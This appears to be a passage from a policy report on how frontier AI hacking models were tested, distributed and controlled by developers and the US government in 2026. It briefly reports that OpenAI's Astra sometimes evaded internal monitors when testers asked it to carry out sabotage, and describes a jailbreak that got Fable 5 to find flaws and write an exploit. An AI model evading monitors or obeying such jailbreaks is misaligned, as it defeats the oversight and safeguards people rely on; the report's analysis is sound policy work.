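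This works only if the security is effective. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal the methods behind AI models, and the experts they consulted worried most about human spies and careless conversations. A rival that learned the methods could train a similar model without stealing any weights. Protection against OC4 or OC5 might also require help from a government's own security agencies. RAND mostly assumed that the thief was foreign, and warned that weights are much harder to secure in a country whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. Security that keeps out rival states may therefore not keep out the developer's own government.

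### What the thresholds miss

A large gain for the strongest actors could go unmeasured. OpenAI did not let its experts help Astra, because it wanted to know what the model could do alone. OpenAI notes that people who use AI to look for vulnerabilities normally suggest ideas and steer the model away from dead ends. An agency would work that way too, with better experts and secret knowledge of its targets.

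Outsiders also know little about what such agencies can already do. The experts RAND consulted agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they know of never become public.

Testing the model alone gives a lower bound on what it can do, which is probably enough for a company deciding whether to release it. If Astra reaches Critical without help, OpenAI already has to apply its strictest safeguards, and a costly classified study of the NSA's hackers wouldn't change that. The rating is less useful for comparing states, because Critical is the top of the scale. A later model could help an agency ten times as much and still get the same rating.

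Developers also don't assess whether a state's rivals have comparable models, although a model, like a zero-day, is worth most to a state when they don't. Astra would deserve its Critical rating under OpenAI's definition whether one country or twenty had such a model. The danger to the public could easily be greater if twenty had one, but each country would gain less of an advantage over the others.

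In the frameworks' defense, a company can test its own model but not the secret models of foreign governments. Amazon's moving baseline comes closer than anything else in the thresholds to measuring relative advantage, but it compares the model with what the public has, and a state cares more about what its rivals have.

Covert persistence is the least tested of the abilities that matter to states, although espionage and pre-positioning both depend on it. The six automated hacking tests OpenAI used on Astra measure the ability to find flaws, exploit them or reverse-engineer programs. None measures whether an intruder could go unnoticed for several months. Irregular did test evasion, the area where Astra barely improved on GPT-5.6 Sol.

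Developers have given stealth some attention. OpenAI's framework mentions new ways of controlling hacked machines remotely, and an earlier Anthropic policy included "hard-to-detect network intrusions". OpenAI also tests whether its models can hide things from the company. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Evading monitors is a related skill, but these monitors were reading the model's reasoning, which the victim of a hack would never see.

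Developers would likely give practical reasons for focusing on exploitation over persistence. A realistic test of persistence would need a busy network, a competent security team and several months, by which time the developer would have a newer model. An intruder also has to get in before it can stay, so tests of exploitation give an earlier warning. That is a good reason to test exploitation first, but developers still know little about persistence, the ability that espionage depends on most.

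Jackson and colleagues suggest combining more of these factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Analysts could enter separate estimates for an attacker's skill, the chance of detection and the damage, and revise them as evidence arrives. The paper's worked example is phishing, for which there is plenty of public data. The attacker could in principle be an intelligence agency, but many of the estimates would then be guesses.

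### Weak states and strong ones

The thresholds are probably more informative about weak states than strong ones. Some military cyber commands that have never run a significant operation may have little more than the ten experienced hackers of an OC3 team. A model that does expert work for a few hundred dollars could help them a great deal, though they would still need organization and knowledge of their targets. A threshold that a developer set with novices or criminals in mind may therefore be a fair warning that more states are about to become capable of cyber offense.

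A Critical rating is good evidence that a model would be worth having for the leading states, but it gives little idea of how much they would gain. A lower rating is poor evidence that a model doesn't matter to them. In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a state-backed group relied on Claude for most of the work, so it was apparently getting real use out of AI. OpenAI did not release a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, its lower threshold, until the following February, though the two companies' models are not directly comparable.

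## Who can use the models kept from the public?

By November 2026, banks, power companies, NATO and the government of Ukraine had access to AI models that the public could use only with strict safeguards, if at all. Anthropic and OpenAI ran separate programs and chose most of the members themselves. The programs were very different in April but looked much alike by autumn.

### The developers' staff

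A developer's employees use a new model before anyone else does. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview on April 7, its staff had already used the model for several weeks and found thousands of zero-days, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the company's staff had found over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system with GPT-5.6-Cyber by the time it was released in August. That model is a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with extra training for hacking.

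Both companies report such flaws to the software's makers. Until the patches come out, employees at the two companies know of zero-days that an intelligence agency would pay a lot for. OpenAI's staff had Astra by August 7, nearly four weeks before the first customers got it on September 3. Before a release, the company itself sets most of the limits on what staff may do with a model, such as the monitoring that OpenAI set up for Astra.

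### Project Glasswing

A restricted-access program gives vetted organizations a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public does not get. Project Glasswing was Anthropic's program for Mythos Preview. Besides itself, Anthropic named eleven participants: the chipmakers Broadcom and NVIDIA, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network equipment maker Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but the announcement did not name them.

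Anthropic gave its partners the model so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It expected the work to include penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, and examining programs without their source code. The arrangement depended on partners doing this work only where they had permission.

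In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein called Glasswing "responsible and necessary" but noted that it would at first reach only a tiny percentage of the world's vulnerable infrastructure. He also expected American interests to come first. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was not a member. Nine days later, it named 17 members of its own program, five of which were also Glasswing partners.

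On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries, including organizations in power, water, health care, communications and hardware. Anthropic was looking for organizations whose code was so widely relied on that a successful attack could be catastrophic, and it estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic had spent several weeks working on the expansion with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government.

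Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders can't check how well it applied its criterion. Organizations had spent two months lobbying the company for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and their persistence may also have helped.

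Anthropic also withheld most details of what its partners found. It explained in a May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), that publishing full details would put people at risk until they had installed the patches. This is a good reason for a delay, but the delay left the public relying mostly on Anthropic's totals and a few examples.

### Uninvited users

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had got into Mythos Preview without Anthropic's permission on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. They got in partly because one of them worked as a contractor for another company, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", as quoted in Arab News' *Anthropic’s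 Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking, and there is no sign that it took the weights. But Anthropic apparently lost control of some access through a supplier, even though it had chosen its partners carefully. If a few forum members could get in within a day, a foreign intelligence service might do the same, and it would have no reason to tell a journalist about it.

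### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, but few people had permission to use the same model with fewer safeguards. On October 6 it let many more people apply for that permission through its *Cyber Verification Program*. The program has three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as investigating intrusions, analyzing malicious software and checking whether a flaw is real. Individuals can apply if they have a paid account and a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorized penetration testing. Only organizations can apply for it. They can have up to 75 users and must show evidence of their security work.

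The highest tier, Specialized Access, is for up to 25 people per organization who test systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews applications for this tier "in collaboration with the US government". Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into it, although the company tells applicants that most operators of critical infrastructure don't need it. The early members therefore seem to have kept more access than a similar organization could easily get today.

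Anthropic bans the mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage, extortion, election interference and attacks that flood a system until it stops working at every tier. Espionage is not on the list, but a government team applying for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. A spy agency could not honestly confirm this about a foreign ministry's network, so it would need a separate agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic also stores most members' data to look for misuse.

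### OpenAI's tiers

On April 16, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the 17 early members of the company's Trusted Access for Cyber program. Seven were banks, and most of the others were technology or security companies. OpenAI's specialized model at the time was GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer hacking requests than the public version.

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained this model mainly to refuse less, so it did not expect the model to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. In one example, a vetted user asked for an exploit for a published flaw, and GPT-5.5 wrote it. When the user asked to try it on a live server, GPT-5.5 offered safer checks instead, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built a program for the attack.

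Trusted Access still blocked stealth, persistence, password theft and attacks on other people's systems, so an agency using the ordinary program would have had no help staying hidden. In June, OpenAI gave an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was better at finding and fixing flaws, to only about 30 partners, according to CyberMaterial.

In August, OpenAI divided the program, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer safeguards that screen requests, though the model itself could still refuse. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber. Blue was useful for routine defense, but it differed little from the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol on the work closest to a real attack. On a test of advanced hacking requests, the public version completed 1.5 percent, Blue 2.0 percent and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0 percent.

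OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the next specialized model on November 5. OpenAI trained it to stay within the limits researchers set, and Red members need separate approval to use it. OpenAI's November rules also gave a less restricted GPT-6.2 Astra only to Red members. OpenAI had tested a Blue version of the original Astra before its release, but under these rules Blue members got the same safeguards as the public. OpenAI was working to change this for the original Astra.

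An individual who wants Blue must have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key, which is a small device that proves who is logging in. OpenAI normally gives Red only to organizations, and a contract with OpenAI does not guarantee approval for either tier. Ordinary members can't pass their access on to customers. But OpenAI lets firms such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike build the models into security products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, so a company that never applied may still benefit from them.

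OpenAI argues that access should be wider because attackers will soon have powerful AI and defenders everywhere need it first. In a statement to Nextgov/FCW, reported in *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders*, it criticized restricting these abilities to "a very small group of approved partners". The description fit Anthropic's Project Glasswing, though the statement did not name Anthropic. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, gave local water utilities as an example of who would benefit, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*.

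The example is a good one, since a program for 50 large organizations would leave out nearly every local utility. But OpenAI also has a commercial interest in wider access, and it has not followed its own argument consistently, because it required more approvals as its models became more capable. Anthropic, meanwhile, went from giving access to about 50 organizations to accepting applications from individuals.

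### Governments and public bodies

Two government testing bodies got early access. Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was reportedly testing Mythos too. OpenAI gave both bodies GPT-5.4-Cyber. They evaluate models, so their access did not directly protect anyone's network.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect networks, including those of banks and power plants. But on April 21 Axios reported that CISA had no access to Mythos, while the NSA was already using it. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and it was unclear whether turmoil there had slowed it down. The gap may therefore not have been deliberate. US officials were negotiating wider access for civilian agencies, so CISA may have received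 the model later.

That same day, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 federal cyber defense staff. Government applicants went through the same vetting as companies. OpenAI was also starting to brief Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

In May, OpenAI announced partnerships with large European telecom and financial firms (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber push with enterprise security partnerships in Europe*). The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, got Mythos in June (cited in SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*). European governments were still frustrated in July, partly because Washington influenced which allies could have the models (The Next Web, *US control of frontier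 AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*).

By November, NATO was a heavy user of OpenAI's models too. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the alliance had used up to 300 billion tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) a month, through the agency that runs its communications. A model may read the same code many times, so the token count is a better guide to what NATO was charged than to what it achieved. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, also lists ENISA, CERT-EU, France's ANSSI and national agencies in Germany and Poland among the European public bodies using OpenAI's models.

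In September, OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to defend civilian infrastructure. Sulmeyer had suggested that Mythos could give Ukraine an advantage over Russia. OpenAI's offer was narrower, since it did not cover attacks on Russian networks.

The line between defense and military use isn't always clear. At NATO's Crossed Swords exercise in 2026, participants used Daybreak to build AI agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on keeping humans in charge. Cyber operations can include attacks, which OpenAI's rules allow on systems whose owners have agreed to them. The owners presumably had agreed in this exercise, but soldiers could use what they learned there elsewhere.

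The table gives the main holders, with the date on which they got access or on which it became public.

| Date in 2026 | Holder | Model or program | Permitted use | Who granted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 7 | Anthropic's staff and some partners | Mythos Preview | Finding and reporting flaws | Anthropic |
| April 7 | 11 named partners and over 40 others | Mythos Preview | Securing their own and open-source software | Anthropic |
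| April 7 to at least April 21 | A few members of a private online forum | Mythos Preview | None | Nobody |
| April | AISI and CAISI | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4-Cyber | Evaluation | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| April 16 | 17 named organizations | Trusted Access for Cyber | Authorized defensive work | OpenAI |
| By April 21 | NSA | Mythos Preview | Testing, according to Axios | Anthropic |
| May 7 | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorized testing, including simulated attacks | OpenAI |
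| June 2 | About 150 more organizations, reportedly including NATO and ENISA | Mythos Preview | Finding and fixing flaws | Anthropic, after working with the US government |
| August 10 | Approved members of Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Authorized exploit development and testing | OpenAI |
| September 23 | Ukraine's government (offer) | Daybreak | Defending civilian infrastructure | OpenAI |
| October 6 | Approved organizations and individuals | Mythos 5.1 | Depends on the tier | Anthropic, with the US government for the highest tier |
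| November 5 | Daybreak Red members with separate approval | GPT-6 Cyber | Authorized exploit development and testing | OpenAI |
| By November 17 | NATO, ANSSI, and German and Polish agencies | Daybreak | Authorized defensive work | OpenAI |

### Who was left out

Anthropic's April announcement described China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks, and none of them is known to have received the model. The same is true of many countries with no record of such attacks. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a list of 14 countries that gained partners in June. Eight are European, and the others are Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea.

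No country in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East is on the list, though the list may be incomplete, since Anthropic put the total above 15. A power company in Kenya still benefits if a Glasswing partner patches software the company uses and the company installs the patch. But without access, it can't use the model to search its own systems for vulnerabilities. Anthropic said in June that it intended to reach many more countries.

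Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, were better placed than most outsiders to get access. The Linux Foundation was a partner from the start, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and individual maintainers could apply for access. But in June, Anthropic still listed maintainers of critical software among those it wanted to add next. In August, it set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Since October, any maintainer has been able to apply for Defense Access. OpenAI offered selected maintainers credits and conditional access to its code-scanning tool.

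Civil society groups got less attention. The members that the two companies named in April included no human-rights or press-freedom organizations, although governments often spy on such groups. Anthropic's June criterion also disadvantaged small groups, because an attack on their systems would not affect 100 million people. Nonprofits and universities can now apply to the Cyber Verification Program, but a group with no security staff may have nobody who can use it.

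## How do governments get and control these models?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose most of the members of their restricted-access programs, but during 2026 the US government gained more and more influence over who could use their models. It tried to remove one developer's products from the military, barred foreigners from that developer's best models, asked another developer to delay a release, and assigned the NSA to decide which models are dangerous. For much of this time, the NSA was reportedly using a model from the company the Pentagon had blacklisted.

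Court opinions, a presidential order and the companies' statements establish most of the dates. Nearly everything known about how intelligence agencies use the models comes from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both phrases from a federal appeals court's opinion, which also gives the dates of the main events. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days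 to accept that language, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models the same month. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude "presents a significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Defense contractors couldn't use Claude for Pentagon work either.

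The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's two bans were too vague to plan around, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. Some defense officials also thought the dispute proved that the company might not be available when the military needed it, which Anthropic denied. OpenAI and Google agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for "all lawful purposes" in classified settings. Both companies say their agreements respect the same two limits, according to Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*. If they are right, the contracts may differ mainly in who decides whether a use violates those limits.

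As far as the public accounts show, hacking foreign computers was never part of the argument. Neither of Anthropic's two bans covers it.

### The NSA and Mythos

In April, two unnamed sources said that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. One of them said that other parts of the department were using it too. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a security risk a month before Mythos Preview was announced. It still had time left to remove the company's older products, but one would have expected the NSA to avoid a new model.

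Other agencies wanted the model too. One administration official told Axios that "there's progress with the White House" but not with the Pentagon. A second official accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to win friends in government. By late April, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the supply-chain label. A source described the guidance to Axios as a way to "save face and bring em back in". Meanwhile, the Pentagon was defending the label in court.

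US Cyber Command, which runs the military's hacking operations, was trying not to depend on any one company. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) quotes Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the command's chief AI officer, as saying that it was building systems that could switch between models, in case operators wanted "an open-source made-in-China model or something very boutique". With an open-weight model, the command wouldn't have to negotiate terms of use with a developer.

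In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) puts their number at about half a dozen. According to *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026), their job was to show officials how to use Mythos and build custom applications for them. The NSA reportedly used the model first on its own systems, then to look for flaws in Microsoft's, and later began exploring offensive operations. Ferreira's headline repeats the claim that the agency is already using Mythos for such operations, but Curry writes that it is unclear whether any were live.

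Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* summarizes a more cautious account that The New York Times published in August. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally, to test the defenses of US military networks and to check how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

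The two accounts are compatible, since finding a weakness is an early step in an attack and an agency can stop there without attacking. Neither the NSA nor Anthropic has confirmed either account. If the Financial Times was right about the engineers, Anthropic supplied both a model and skilled people, whom Smeets thought cyber forces needed most. The company would also have known at least roughly what the agency wanted to do.

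### The June 2 executive order

In May several large technology companies agreed to share models with the government before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Officials could review the models but were not blocking releases. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that gave the NSA the central role in this process.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs several agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as banks and power companies, and may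 work with the government to choose those partners.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

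Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorize a licensing requirement. But a developer can't decline if the NSA classifies its model as covered, as Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, has pointed out. The NSA also doesn't have to share its results with the developer, since the order calls for sharing only "as appropriate".

The NSA is well placed to run these tests because, unlike a developer, it knows what its own hackers can already do. Its threshold could therefore measure a gain in state power much better than the developers' thresholds do. But the public wouldn't see the measurements, and the agency has its own interest in the models it is judging.

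The public may also lose some information it used to get. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd raised reports that officials had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

A separate national security directive that month required intelligence and defense agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay, according to Defense One.

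### The export ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter that applied export controls to both models. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter barred all foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

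Export controls can cover giving a foreigner access to technology inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export, as well as sending goods across a border. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the directive did not bar. Its older models stayed available.

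The letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, said that officials had told the company verbally about a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a prompt that got past the safeguards. Given this prompt, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

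Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. If these tests were fair, the jailbreak gave foreigners almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and the government has not published its account. Still, Anthropic named the models it had tested, so Amazon and the government could check the claim. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

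The government had some reason to worry, because a minor jailbreak can indicate that worse ones exist. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, pointed out that every AI model so far has been jailbroken, and argued that if Mythos is as dangerous as claimed, Fable 5 may be too. Anthropic itself had been telling the public how dangerous Mythos was. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a government will eventually believe you "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release."

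These arguments apply better to Fable 5 than to Mythos 5. Only a small number of vetted organizations had Mythos 5, and their version lacked some of the safeguards that the jailbreak evaded. The ban on Mythos 5 makes more sense if officials objected to foreigners having such a model at all, but they had worked with Anthropic on the June expansion of Project Glasswing to more than 15 countries.

Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic for defying the Pentagon. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for Trump, couldn't tell whether the motive was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, collected these reactions within hours of the order. What happened to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence for the second of Ball's explanations.

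### The NSA loses access

The order also disrupted the government's own work. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites two unnamed people who said that parts of the NSA had lost Mythos 5, though the agency might still have earlier versions under other arrangements. The Pentagon had worried that Anthropic might leave it without a tool it relied on. In June Anthropic did switch off a model the NSA was using, but because of an order from another part of the same administration.

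Around this time Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, claimed that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had said the model got into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. The Economist later cited the remark, and it spread widely online.

The Economist's defense editor then posted a correction. A US official had told him that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work was a red-team exercise, in which authorized testers attack a network to find its weaknesses. The official also said that the NSA's red teams could no longer use Mythos, because they had received it through Project Glasswing.

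The correction rules out the most frightening reading, that the model had attacked classified systems on its own or for an enemy. It doesn't establish how many systems the testers got into or how quickly. It also comes from one unnamed official, while Warner was repeating a private conversation. Mythos may well have performed impressively on those networks, but "almost all" is not a reliable figure.

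### How access came back

Mythos 5 returned first, on June 26, when the government approved it for a set of US organizations. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that exporting either model "no longer required" a license, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Users around the world got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government on returning Mythos 5 to its other partners in the US and abroad.

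In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognize the technique from the Amazon report. It blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, at the cost of stopping more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised to give the government:

- expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
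- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- its reports on attackers before it publishes them
- staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research

Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) notes that the controls ended after the company agreed to steps against misuse. Some of these steps continued earlier work, and Anthropic presented all of them as voluntary. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The directive concerned foreigners, but it ended without any lasting limit on foreign users of Fable 5. As a result of the dispute, the government can learn more about Anthropic's models before their release.

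### The request to limit GPT-5.6

On June 25, an unnamed source told Axios that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had asked OpenAI to give its upcoming model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government approved. The source said they did so because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

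OpenAI confirmed the request the next day. In a blog post that Cybersecurity Dive quotes, the company said it was starting with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It also complained that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners".

Accounts differ on whether the government was approving customers. Fortune (2026) reported, citing OpenAI, that the government had to clear customers before they could use the model. OpenAI executives told WIRED that they sent the government a list and got feedback, but said they couldn't share how the White House made its decisions (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that when the limits ended in July, a White House official denied having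 given OpenAI a "green light", saying that no company needs one. OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9.

The official was right that no law required OpenAI to wait. But the company had just watched the Commerce Department take Anthropic's best models off the market with a single letter, and refusing would have been a considerable risk. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, who called voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress". Existing law may well not let the president force a company to hand over a model for testing, but the June directive showed that the government could make it very expensive to sell a model that officials were unhappy with.

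The administration gave Anthropic a binding order after its release, but it made a request to OpenAI before release. OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before the June directive. The administration's dislike of Anthropic may have made it quicker to use force. But it also held back OpenAI, which was on better terms with the Pentagon, and this suggests that officials were genuinely worried about hacking.

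Sacks, a Trump ally and by then a former adviser, objected that restricting America's best models meant abandoning the pro-innovation strategy Trump had announced a year earlier. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

### The testing program

The White House finished the voluntary testing framework in early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It told developers that the program would not include open-weight models. On the same day, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said he wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

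Excluding open-weight models leaves a large gap. Nobody can recall them after release, so early testing would be more useful for them than for closed models. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and their makers would be unlikely to bring them to the NSA.

Later that month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Maryland that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it. He did not name the companies or say whether any of them had given the agency an unreleased model. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a company's ordinary service, running a copy on government computers or testing a model against classified networks. Each gives the agency a different degree of independence. With its own copy, for example, it would be much less exposed to a shutdown like the one in June.

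Kosiba's statement is the best official evidence that the NSA wants these models for its own work as well as for safety tests. He also said people would always check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law.

### Two courts

Anthropic challenged the supply-chain label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company, calling the government's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Pentagon could still stop buying Claude if it disliked the terms, but could not use the dispute to make other agencies cut ties with Anthropic or to keep military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

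On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude in its systems as a national security risk. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. After the two rulings, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but it had lost its wider campaign against the company.

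Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

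### Encryption

On December 2 the NSA warned the operators of national security systems to move faster to new forms of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, which could in theory break many current forms. The warning followed advances in mathematics that AI companies had privately disclosed to the government, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026). On December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026) quotes a joint statement by three US agencies that the weaknesses did "not present an immediate and widespread threat".

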